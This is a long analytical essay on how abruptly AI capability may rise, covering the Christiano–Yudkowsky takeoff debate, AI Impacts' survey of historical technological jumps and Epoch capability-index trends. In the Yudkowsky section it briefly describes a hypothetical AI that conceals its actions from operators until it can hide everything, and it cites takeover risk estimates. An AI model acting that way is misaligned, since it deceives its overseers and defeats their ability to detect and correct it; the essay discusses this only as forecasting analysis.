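Christiano now thinks a very abrupt change could be close. In a November 2026 interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He thought the risk of AI taking over in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

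Paul Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI is automating AI development, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labour. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano also gave this warning in three public talks, the Hinton lectures. In the interview, Christiano said there was very little chance that the transition would look smooth.

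This is less of a reversal than it sounds. In its account of the earlier debate, Astral Codex Ten reported that Christiano, the leading gradualist, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano's picture today is remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016, apart from the timing.

But it does conflict with the growth test. If superintelligence arrives by late 2027 and doubles world output within a year, a slow takeoff would require output to have already doubled over an earlier four-year period. At 3% a year, output grows by only about 13% in four years. The takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's definition, unless superintelligence took several years to affect output. The 2018 essay is therefore no longer a good guide to what Christiano expects.

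Other forecasters also distinguish how fast progress is from how gradual it is. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is late for the field. Yet *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that he gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Someone who expects slow progress can therefore still have good reason to prepare for a sudden change.

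Progress can also speed up. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats this as strong evidence that AI research will be automated soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

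### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay line by line in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that every invention has precursors but denies that the precursors must have comparable effects. He argues that a system with 19 of the 20 insights behind a later AI need not have 95% of that AI's intelligence, and that a system with 95% of its intelligence need not have even 10% of its impact.

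His examples include AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which combined mostly familiar techniques but still broke the trend in Go performance. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none that flew 80% slower. No earlier cryptocurrency used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and carried 10% as many transactions.

One answer is that few people were working on cryptocurrencies before Bitcoin, so nobody was competing to make the intermediate advances. AI Impacts has a similar doubt about AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned several games with one system. A jump on that measure is weak evidence about AI in general if nobody had put much effort into it before. This explanation fits AlphaGo less well, because programmers had worked on Go for decades.

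Yudkowsky's favourite example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have most of our brain machinery but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that AI developers select for usefulness and evolution did not, so developers should find useful intermediate systems that evolution passed over. AI Impacts gives the same reply and adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and the sharing of innovations rather than to vastly superior individual minds.

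Yudkowsky answers that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for. Relatively few genetic changes turned an ape brain into a human one, which could handle nuclear physics as well as stone tools. Small changes can therefore have very wide effects, whether evolution or a developer finds them. This seems right about what is possible, but it doesn't show that developers, who are searching deliberately, will miss all the intermediate levels of ability.

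He also argues that a smooth rise in ability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of what it does from its operators might still be caught, so it would have reason to wait and act only once it was confident of hiding everything. Even if its skill at concealment had improved slowly, the operators would have seen no smaller version of that behaviour beforehand.

Yudkowsky thought regulation could also hide the effects of weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would barely speed up its deployment, he argued, because design time is no longer the main obstacle. He therefore expected growth to stay near 5% until an AI was powerful enough to get around such barriers, and then expected that AI to kill everyone.

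Yudkowsky's last argument is that AI capable of improving AI could cross a feedback threshold similar to the one in a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. The threshold is *k* = 1, where *k*, the multiplication factor, is the ratio of each generation's size to the previous one's. After 10,000 generations, a *k* of 0.999 reduces the number of neutrons to about 1/22,000 of what it was, while a *k* of 1.001 increases it about 22,000 times.

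The reactor also shows how a slow approach can give warning. If an outside source steadily adds neutrons, a reactor below the threshold settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times the number added per generation:

| Multiplication factor *k* | Neutrons per neutron added |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

An operator who raises *k* slowly will therefore see the output climb steeply before it runs away. But once *k* passes 1, how fast the output grows depends on the feedback, not on how long *k* took to get there. Slow progress may leave more time before such a threshold without slowing what happens after it.

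Yudkowsky shows that Christiano's inference from "slightly worse" to "nearly as useful" can fail, and he presents his own scenarios only as possible counterexamples. How far the inference holds for AI is partly an empirical question. OpenAI's heavy use of its own agents shows that systems well short of AGI are already valuable, which supports Christiano. Growth in world output has so far been nowhere near 19%, which fits Yudkowsky's view of institutions better.

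### Twenty obstacles

Whether slow progress is gradual depends largely on how useful partial solutions are. As a toy model, suppose there are 20 obstacles to AGI and developers overcome one every six months, finishing after ten years. If each solution adds 5% of the final value, progress is gradual. If nothing works until developers have overcome all 20, the same pace of research produces no value for ten years and then all of it in a day.

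Most real work is probably somewhere in between. Suppose each task depends on *m* of the 20 obstacles, chosen at random, and AI can do the task only when developers have overcome all of them. After *n* solutions, the share of tasks that AI can do is

$$\text{share} = \binom{n}{m} \Big/ \binom{20}{m}$$

| Obstacles per task (*m*) | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | Year 9 | Year 9.5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
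| 1 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| 5 | 2% | 19% | 55% | 75% | 100% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 2% | 24% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last solution always adds *m*/20 of the tasks. With five obstacles per task, AI looks nearly useless halfway through the decade, but the share of tasks it can do rises from 19% to 100% in the last two and a half years. People who extrapolated from the first five years would be badly surprised, even though no solution adds more than a quarter of the tasks.

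Current AI doesn't need every problem solved at once, because models are useful even though they are unreliable and lack continual learning. But fully automating a job is closer to the bottom of the table than helping with it is. A model that monitors training runs well but writes poor code can help an engineer but not replace one.

AI Impacts replies to the argument from uneven skills with a related point, that new technology can usually work alongside people before it replaces them. According to that argument, the first AI able to replace a person will be far better than people at some parts of the job, since it has to be good enough at all of them. For example, a self-driving car safe enough for every road may be much better than a human driver at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. But drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving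 cars will not cause a jump in navigation.

AI Impacts acknowledges that some abilities are hard to share in this way. A computer that reacts quickly but can't drive safely cannot make a human driver react faster. The part of a job that people still do can also limit output. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person does the rest, that person can complete ten times as many jobs. At 95% the figure is 20 times, and at 100% the person's time no longer limits output. Human help therefore makes the early gains more gradual, but output can still rise steeply as the last parts of the job are automated.

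### Cheap copies and valuable thresholds

One argument for a jump is that, after the breakthrough, a developer can run many copies of an AGI at little extra cost. But the copies usually replace a slightly worse program, as in AI Impacts' example of the audio player, so copying can only enlarge an existing jump.

AI Impacts gives much the same answer to a version of this argument based on computing power. In this version, searching for an AGI design is likely to take more computation than training a system, and training is likely to take more than running it. A developer with enough computing power for the search could then run vast numbers of AGI systems as soon as it succeeds. AI Impacts replies that the gain is small if those copies replace slightly worse programs already running on the same chips. It is less sure of this reply, and thinks it may have failed to understand a stronger form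 of the argument.

Steady technical progress could also cause a sudden change if a technology becomes much more valuable once it passes some threshold. AI Impacts replies with the example of an imaginary gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 metres per second than just under. If existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make one that reaches 500. The new gun is much better but also much more expensive, so value for money hardly changes.

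This helps less than it seems to, because the bullet's speed still jumps from 100 to 500 metres per second. The jump has little effect on the buyer's finances, but it makes the gun much more dangerous. If we are concerned about what an AI system can do, an enormous development cost doesn't make its arrival gradual.

The value of AI might jump when it passes human ability, since AI slightly worse than people could be worth little and AI slightly better could be worth a great deal. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely because human skill varies widely and AI compares better with people on some tasks than on others. AI should therefore overtake people one group and one task at a time.

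It is harder to dismiss the argument that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. If it does, researchers might find that algorithm in a single step, which could be enormous. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are rare, so simplicity alone is weak evidence for a jump. It would change its mind given strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps. Its answer depends on the historical record, which contains few inventions as general as intelligence.

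### A missing insight

Some researchers expect slow progress toward AGI to end suddenly. They think language models will fall short of AGI and that capability will leap once someone finds a different approach. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis predicted that none of the known ways of improving language models would lead to AGI. He thought someone would find the missing approach at an unknown time, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone would die within a year of the discovery.

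In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, explains how the leap could happen. He thinks a fairly simple learning method, similar to the one in the human brain, remains undiscovered. He guesses that once a system built on it does anything impressive, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. Thirty researchers sharing that work equally would need at most a year. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction* (Shapira, May 2026) discusses Byrnes's claim that language models are not the final paradigm, so he was apparently still making this case then.

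Christiano's slightly worse version would exist in this scenario too, but it might have no commercial value. Early versions of the new method would lose to language models with years of investment behind them. Few people outside the research group would have a reason to use the new method or pay attention to it.

Suppose language models score 100 on some index and gain 10 points a year. A new method starts at 20 and gains 20 points a month. It catches up with language models after a little over four months, so the best available score starts rising much faster at that point but doesn't jump. However, if the developer publishes nothing until the end of the year, outsiders see a score of 260 where they expected 110. This is a jump of (260 − 100)/10 − 1 = 15 years by AI Impacts' formula.

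Reasoning models are a partial test of this view. They arrived in 2024, after developers added large-scale reinforcement learning to pretraining. In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the slope of the frontier ECI score roughly doubled at about the time these models arrived, and was fairly constant before and after. OpenAI's models account for most of the change. The slope for Anthropic's models doubled similarly about a year later, and nostalgebraist suspects this was because Anthropic adopted the same method later.

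Reinforcement learning was an important new method, but it changed the rate of progress without causing a sudden jump. This is some evidence against the missing-insight view, though Byrnes could fairly reply that reinforcement learning was added to language models and didn't replace them. Language models have also kept improving since he and Ruthenis wrote, as the recent results in mathematics show. This makes a long stall look less likely than it did in 2025, although it doesn't rule out a better method.

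### Overhang

A late insight may also arrive when much more computing power is available. If developers' computing power grows fivefold a year, a three-year delay multiplies it by 5³, or 125. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* cites Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg for the view that such a hardware overhang could lead to a hard takeoff. In that case, slow progress makes a jump more likely, because each year of delay adds more hardware.

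A 125-fold increase in computation is large. If the new method followed the scaling law for language models, the increase would reduce its loss by about 21%. For comparison, OpenAI's internal scores improved by about 16% between GPT-4 and its recent model. The developer could instead keep the system at its original size and run 125 times as many copies.

But developers already use the available chips for weaker methods. AI Impacts replies similarly to the argument that larger brains, and so more hardware, bring disproportionate gains. If hardware is such a cheap way to improve performance, developers should already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they approach AGI. A jump would then require a sudden opportunity to use more hardware, for instance through the discovery of one crucial algorithm.

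When a new method replaces an old one, the best available capability jumps by the difference between their performance on the same hardware. Waiting makes this jump larger only if the new method gains more from extra computation. Suppose computing power grows 125-fold over three years, which is about 2.1 factors of ten, and the old method gains 10 points on some index for every tenfold increase. If the new method also gains 10, waiting three years adds nothing to the jump. If it gains 15, the gap widens by 5 points with every tenfold increase, so waiting adds about 10 points.

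Researchers also test new methods on a few chips first, then fix what goes wrong and increase the scale in stages, as developers did with reinforcement learning for reasoning models. This gives them, and perhaps others, a series of weaker versions to learn from.

But the stages can be short when the hardware is already in place. Suppose a method starts on a thousandth of a developer's chips and the developer gives it ten times more every three months. After nine months, it uses all of them. Waiting for the developer's total computing power to grow a thousandfold, at five times a year, would take more than four years. Developers can also reassign chips quickly, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra.

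Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the first truly general systems. He finds it very plausible that they will be weaker than humans, because developers will reach generality early. But someone could then give one of them a hundred times more computing power. The weaker version would have come first, as Christiano predicted, but perhaps not early enough to matter.

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for technologies that surged after a pause because their inputs had kept improving, and found no good example. This is a reason to doubt that overhangs are common. It is weaker evidence about AI than about most technologies, because a developer can move its chips to a new method by changing software, whereas a new kind of engine needs a new factory.

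### When slow progress does predict gradual progress

Slow progress is most likely to be gradual when developers are short of something they buy in increasing amounts, such as chips, electricity or data. They use each purchase as they get it, and each one brings a small improvement. Slow progress is least likely to be gradual when developers have plenty of money and hardware but lack a necessary idea. Unused resources can then accumulate until someone finds the idea, which can lead to a large improvement all at once.

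For slow progress to be gradual, partial solutions must also be useful. Reliability is a mixed case, because a small technical improvement can make a large practical difference, but intermediate levels are useful too. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate from 37% to 90%. At 99.5%, the model completes 61% of the tasks.

Several developers have to be close to the frontier and release or sell their weaker systems. If one company is far ahead or keeps its models to itself, the profit motive in Christiano's argument no longer guarantees that the public will see the intermediate steps. The intermediate systems must also stay in use for longer than governments and companies take to respond. For example, a two-year gap helps little if a new safety law takes three years. Finally, there must be no threshold just ahead, like the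 critical point in a nuclear reactor, beyond which AI speeds up its own development.

Expensive pretraining and scarce chips meet these conditions fairly well, so if they slow progress, it will probably still be gradual. A jump is more likely if the main obstacle is a lack of continual learning. One discovery that let models learn on the job as people do could improve performance in almost every occupation at once, on hardware that developers already own. The jump would be smaller if saved notes and frequent retraining already provided most of the benefit.

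## How often technologies have jumped

The history of other technologies is a rough check on these arguments. The rarer large jumps have been, the stronger the reasons must be for expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, including the height of buildings, the length of bridges and the intensity of artificial light.

### How AI Impacts chose and measured its trends

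The group gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that it asked people on Facebook and Quora, searched for images of abrupt graphs and offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. The group then dropped or postponed the suggestions for which it could find no data.

To extrapolate each trend, AI Impacts' researchers assumed it was a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly followed another shape. They used the average rate between the first and last points of whichever period seemed relevant. They could decide that a trend had entered a new, faster period, but usually only after two surprising records in a row.

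The group was most interested in jumps that were both large (at least 100 years of past progress) and robust (clear departures from the earlier trend). By size alone, one of the largest jumps in the collection is Columbus's second voyage, which was so much faster than his first that it counts as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) attributes the difference to chance, the crew's experience and their knowledge of where they were going.

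AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists ten events that caused large, robust jumps:

| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
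| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
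| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another 53 events were smaller or less clear. Five were robust jumps of only 10 to 100 years of progress. The other 48 broke from trends so noisy or sparse that the break was not very surprising. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and 18 had no jump of ten years or more.

### Jumps per year and jumps per unit of progress

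AI Impacts reports that the average trend had a large, robust jump only about once in a thousand years, a chance of about 0.1% a year, yet that these jumps supplied about 14% of its total progress. These two summary figures look inconsistent.

Jumps can be rare and still account for a sizeable share of total progress, because one jump can equal many years of ordinary progress. Suppose a measure gains one point a year for 1,000 years and also jumps once, by 163 points. The jump happens in only 0.1% of the years but accounts for 163 of the 1,163 points, or 14%.

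The yearly rate of 0.1% is the natural starting point for estimating the chance of a large jump in AI over the next ten years, and gives about 1%. But AGI is a level of capability, and the chance that AI will reach it in a jump depends on the share of progress that technologies make in jumps. For that forecast, 14% is the better starting point. It also doesn't depend on how long AGI takes. The yearly rate would give about 4% over forty years, because there are more years in which a jump could happen.

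Neither figure is very stable. Large, robust jumps accounted for 38% of progress on average in the trends that had at least one, and for none in the rest. Pooling all the years of all the trends lowers the yearly rate from 0.1% to about 0.02%, because some trends include thousands of early years with poor data. But nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987, so an average that includes ancient history probably understates the modern rate.

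### How aircraft overtook ships

For most of the nineteenth century, ships crossed the Atlantic a little faster each decade. According to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, steamships took more than ten days in the late 1830s and about six by the 1870s. Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service, and the record speed rose gradually.

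Aircraft were fast enough to compete with ocean liners almost from the start. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed for a liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump. Even that overstates its lead, because it compares a top speed with an average over thousands of miles. However, early aircraft could not make the crossing, because they flew only hundreds of feet and a non-stop flight required a range of about 1,600 miles.

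Over the next sixteen years, aircraft gained speed and range. Their speed rose faster than that of ships, but this had no effect on the Atlantic record because no aircraft could get across. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of improvements in aircraft speed showed up in the record in a single day.

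Rockets overtook aircraft in much the same way in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so the distance it covers depends on how fast it is going when the engines stop. Grace calculates that it needs to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first missile to do so was therefore bound to be much faster than aircraft. It cut the minimum time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. Grace notes that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

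AI could jump in the same way if models became reliable enough to work unchecked, because the speed they had gained over many years would suddenly increase the amount of work they finished. The jump would surprise people who tracked only finished work, though they might see it coming if they also tracked reliability.

### Why nuclear weapons jumped on one measure and not another

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT are needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, the rating of the best explosives rose from roughly 0.5 to roughly 2. Fat Man, the atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki, had a rating of about 4,500.

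Going from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 is about 11 more, which would have taken some 5,600 years at that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years. Its estimate stays above 3,000 years under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

The price of an explosion is another matter. These are AI Impacts' estimates in 2014 dollars:

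| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bombs, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, including development | $111,000 |

By these figures, the first nuclear weapons were no cheaper than ordinary explosives per unit of energy. But the estimates are weak. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the rest of the bomb, which may have cost much more than the explosive. The figure for the cost of one more nuclear bomb comes from an anecdote in which Fat Man's pilot told an admiral, just before take-off, that the weapon had cost about $25 million.

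AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements there and have plenty of small ones to find. This fits Christiano's argument that investors will fill profitable gaps. But the destructive power of a bomb that one aircraft could carry did jump, even though it mattered a great deal to the war.

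Investors also had very little time to fill the gap. A few years before 1945, most physicists did not think nuclear weapons were possible. Once the American government realised they were, it tried to build them almost immediately. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that nuclear weapons were probably already worth paying for when scientists discovered they were possible. The bomb is therefore a fairly close precedent for the missing-insight view of AGI, in which researchers find the crucial idea only when they already have the resources to exploit it.

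### Which measures jump, and what follows

Most jumps occurred in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are good to have but are not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its main job had a large jump.

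Those six trends are a small sample. If each had the 39% chance of a large jump found across the whole collection (counting jumps that were not robust), there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them would have a large jump. Even so, the absence of large jumps among them is some reason to think 14% is too high for an overall measure of AI capability, such as the ECI. Particular skills that developers are not trying hard to improve may be more likely to jump.

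Jumps also tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had sped up or slowed down sharply at least once. In 14 of those 15, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. The aircraft speed record rose by 16 miles an hour a year until a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it in 1956, and by 129 miles an hour a year after that.

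If this pattern holds for AI, a jump after years of slow progress would suggest that the earlier rate is no longer a good basis for forecasts. Grace describes the finding as a quick observation that needs checking, and the method may exaggerate it. When a trend speeds up, AI Impacts usually keeps using the old, slower rate for a while, so the first fast result can count as a jump.

There are also clear exceptions. The Egyptians went from the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser to a 146.5-metre pyramid in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

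### How far to trust the figures

The biggest weakness is that AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps. It describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The ten events are also not independent, since four come from three closely related trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

The data are often poor. AI Impacts had no long data series for ship size in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with Royal Navy warships. It also left out the fall in book prices after the invention of printing because the earlier prices were too uncertain. Poor data can hide real jumps or create false ones. Grace expects many details to be wrong but would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three of the ten events.

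Despite these problems, the 2020 update made Grace think jumps were more common than she had believed, though "still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few, but the group then received better suggestions and came across many jumps where it wasn't looking for them.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps, and read up on each one. He judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps, or 24% of the list, seemed big to him. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be four of the 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%.

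That is less than a third of AI Impacts' 32%, as one would expect if the group's trends were unusually jumpy. The guess of a third has some support, because a researcher from AI Impacts commented that the group had studied eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. But Sempere relied on his own impressions instead of measurements, and he admits that his interest in jumps may have led him to see too many.

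Sempere also estimated how long big jumps take to arrive. Excluding printing, they took 88 years on average, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. This suggests that a technology that will jump at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year. Multiplying by the 10% chance that a technology jumps at all gives 0.1% a year for technologies in general. This matches AI Impacts' figure partly by luck, because AI Impacts' average includes many centuries before 1750.

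For AI, Sempere raised his estimates to a 30% chance that a large, robust jump ever happens and, if so, a 2% chance of one each year. Together these imply a 5% to 6% chance over ten years. He says he did not make the adjustment in a principled way. It was partly a response to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had about ten times as many weights as the largest model before it. Several readers replied that GPT-3 had merely continued an existing trend at greater expense.

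### The two AI trends

AI Impacts studied only two trends in AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The small jump in chess around 2008 was partly due to faster hardware. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the Swedish association switched to faster test computers at about the same time as a much stronger program appeared.

The other trend comes from ImageNet, an annual competition in which programs label photographs. Every team got at least 25% of the images wrong in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got only 16.4% wrong, and AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that this was less than ten years ahead of the trend, though the trend was based on just two years of results. AlexNet's success led much of the field to switch to neural networks, so an advance can be very important without counting as a jump.

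A ten-year jump is also much harder in a fast-moving field. If a measure of AI doubles every five months, ten years of progress is 24 doublings, or about a 17-million-fold improvement. One reader of Sempere's post considered a secret AI project that cost a trillion dollars, about ten thousand times as much as the projects of the time. Even that project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power.

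As long as AI improves quickly, almost any advance will count as gradual by AI Impacts' standard, including some that would be dangerous. If progress slowed to one doubling every five years, a single fourfold improvement would count as a ten-year jump.

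## Whether AI capability has risen smoothly

For language models, the longest records of capability are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons. Both have risen in small steps since 2023 and sped up during 2024. Scores on individual tests have risen much less smoothly. On some, one model after another scored near zero before scores rose sharply within months.

### Record scores on the ECI

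Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score once it has results from at least four benchmarks. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and fits every other model to that scale. Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so a rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. This makes it convenient for AI Impacts' formula, which converts an advance into years of earlier progress.

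The obvious place to look for a jump is September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 (June 2024). The record therefore rose by 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. Twelve weeks later, o1-preview scored 135.8:

$$\text{size} = \frac{135.8 - 130.0}{3.0} - 0.23 \approx 1.7 \text{ years}$$

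Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, so old scores shift slightly. GPT-4 scores 125.8 in another edition, which alone reduces the jump to a year and a half. The uncertainty in o1-preview's score matters more, because Epoch's 90% interval runs from 132.2 to 139.3, and the jump could therefore be anything from six months to almost three years.

Since September 2024, however, the record has risen by about 14 points a year. At that pace, o1-preview's 5.8-point gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take five months. It came after nearly three, so o1-preview was only about two months ahead of that pace.

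GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, scored 167. The previous record in Epoch's table was Claude Fable 5's 162.5, from twelve weeks earlier. At 14 points a year, Astra's lead over the trend was

$$\text{size} = \frac{167 - 162.5}{14} - 0.24 \approx 0.08 \text{ years},$$

or about a month. At 3 points a year, it would have been fifteen months.

Epoch has published two other estimates of the older rate. Its September analysis gives 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch analysis, which used data going back to 2021, gives about 8 points a year before April 2024. The size of each jump depends on the rate:

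| Earlier rate (points a year) | Source of the rate | o1-preview ahead by | GPT-6 Astra ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 months | 15 months |
| 6 | Epoch's line for models without reasoning | 9 months | 6 months |
| 8 | Epoch's estimate for the period before April 2024 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 14 | Epoch's line for reasoning models | 2 months | 1 month |

A forecaster in August 2024 could have known only the slower rates, so o1-preview was a surprise, equal to between six months and two years of progress at those rates. By 2026 the faster rate had lasted two years, and Astra was close to what anyone forecasting from it would have expected. Neither jump was close to ten years of progress, the minimum that AI Impacts counts as a moderate discontinuity.

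A change of slope looks like a jump to people who check rarely. Someone who last checked in June 2024 and assumed growth of 3 points a year would have expected a record of only about 137 by September 2026, so Astra's 167 would seem roughly ten years early. That just meets AI Impacts' standard, although more than a dozen models set records in between and none was close to ten years ahead of the last.

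### A jump, a bend or both

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch tested whether the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and other measures of AI capability had jumped, sped up or done both. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. Two separate straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models, did best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

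Epoch's September lines show roughly how big that one-off jump was. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the older line at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the older rate, though o1-preview was below the reasoning line. The change of slope has had a much larger effect. The reasoning line rises 8 points a year faster than the older one, which added another 4.7 points in about seven months and about 16 by September 2026.

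Several curves that bend gradually predicted almost as well as the two lines. Epoch's earlier analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. If that date is right, the acceleration began before reasoning models were released. The record is too short to distinguish a sharp break in September from a gradual bend that began in spring.

A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such problems, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so their agreement may partly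 reflect what developers chose to train models on and what testers find easy to test.

GPT-4 may have been a bigger jump than o1-preview. It scored 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model line behind the original ChatGPT. At 8 points a year, a 13-point gain would take about 20 months, but OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, which would put it well over a year ahead of the trend. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 then held the top score for about a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. But Epoch warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the trend GPT-4 departed from is mostly guesswork.

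The most recent possible departure from the trend is Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026. It scored 173.4 according to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second on 169.8. Epoch's trend line, extended to mid-November, gives 168.0. That puts Fable 5.2 more than four months ahead of the line, and over three times as far above it as any record in Epoch's September table. Its score is still within Epoch's 90% range for the next record, 164.5 to 174.1. One model isn't enough to tell whether the slope has changed again, and if the next few records fall back towards the line, Fable 5.2 will look like ordinary scatter.

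### How much smoothness the index can show

Part of the ECI's smoothness comes from competition, which fits Christiano's argument, since rivals fill the gaps between one company's releases. The record belongs to whichever company is ahead, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the record rises about 2 points in seven weeks. If only one company had been at the frontier and had released a model every two years, the same research would have produced steps of 28 points.

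The index may also understate a very large jump. When a model gets nearly everything right, its scores show that it is better than earlier models but give little indication of how much better. Epoch adds harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on old ones, but estimates at the top of the scale are always the least certain. In Epoch's summer table, the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro extended 9 points above the central estimate and only 3 below.

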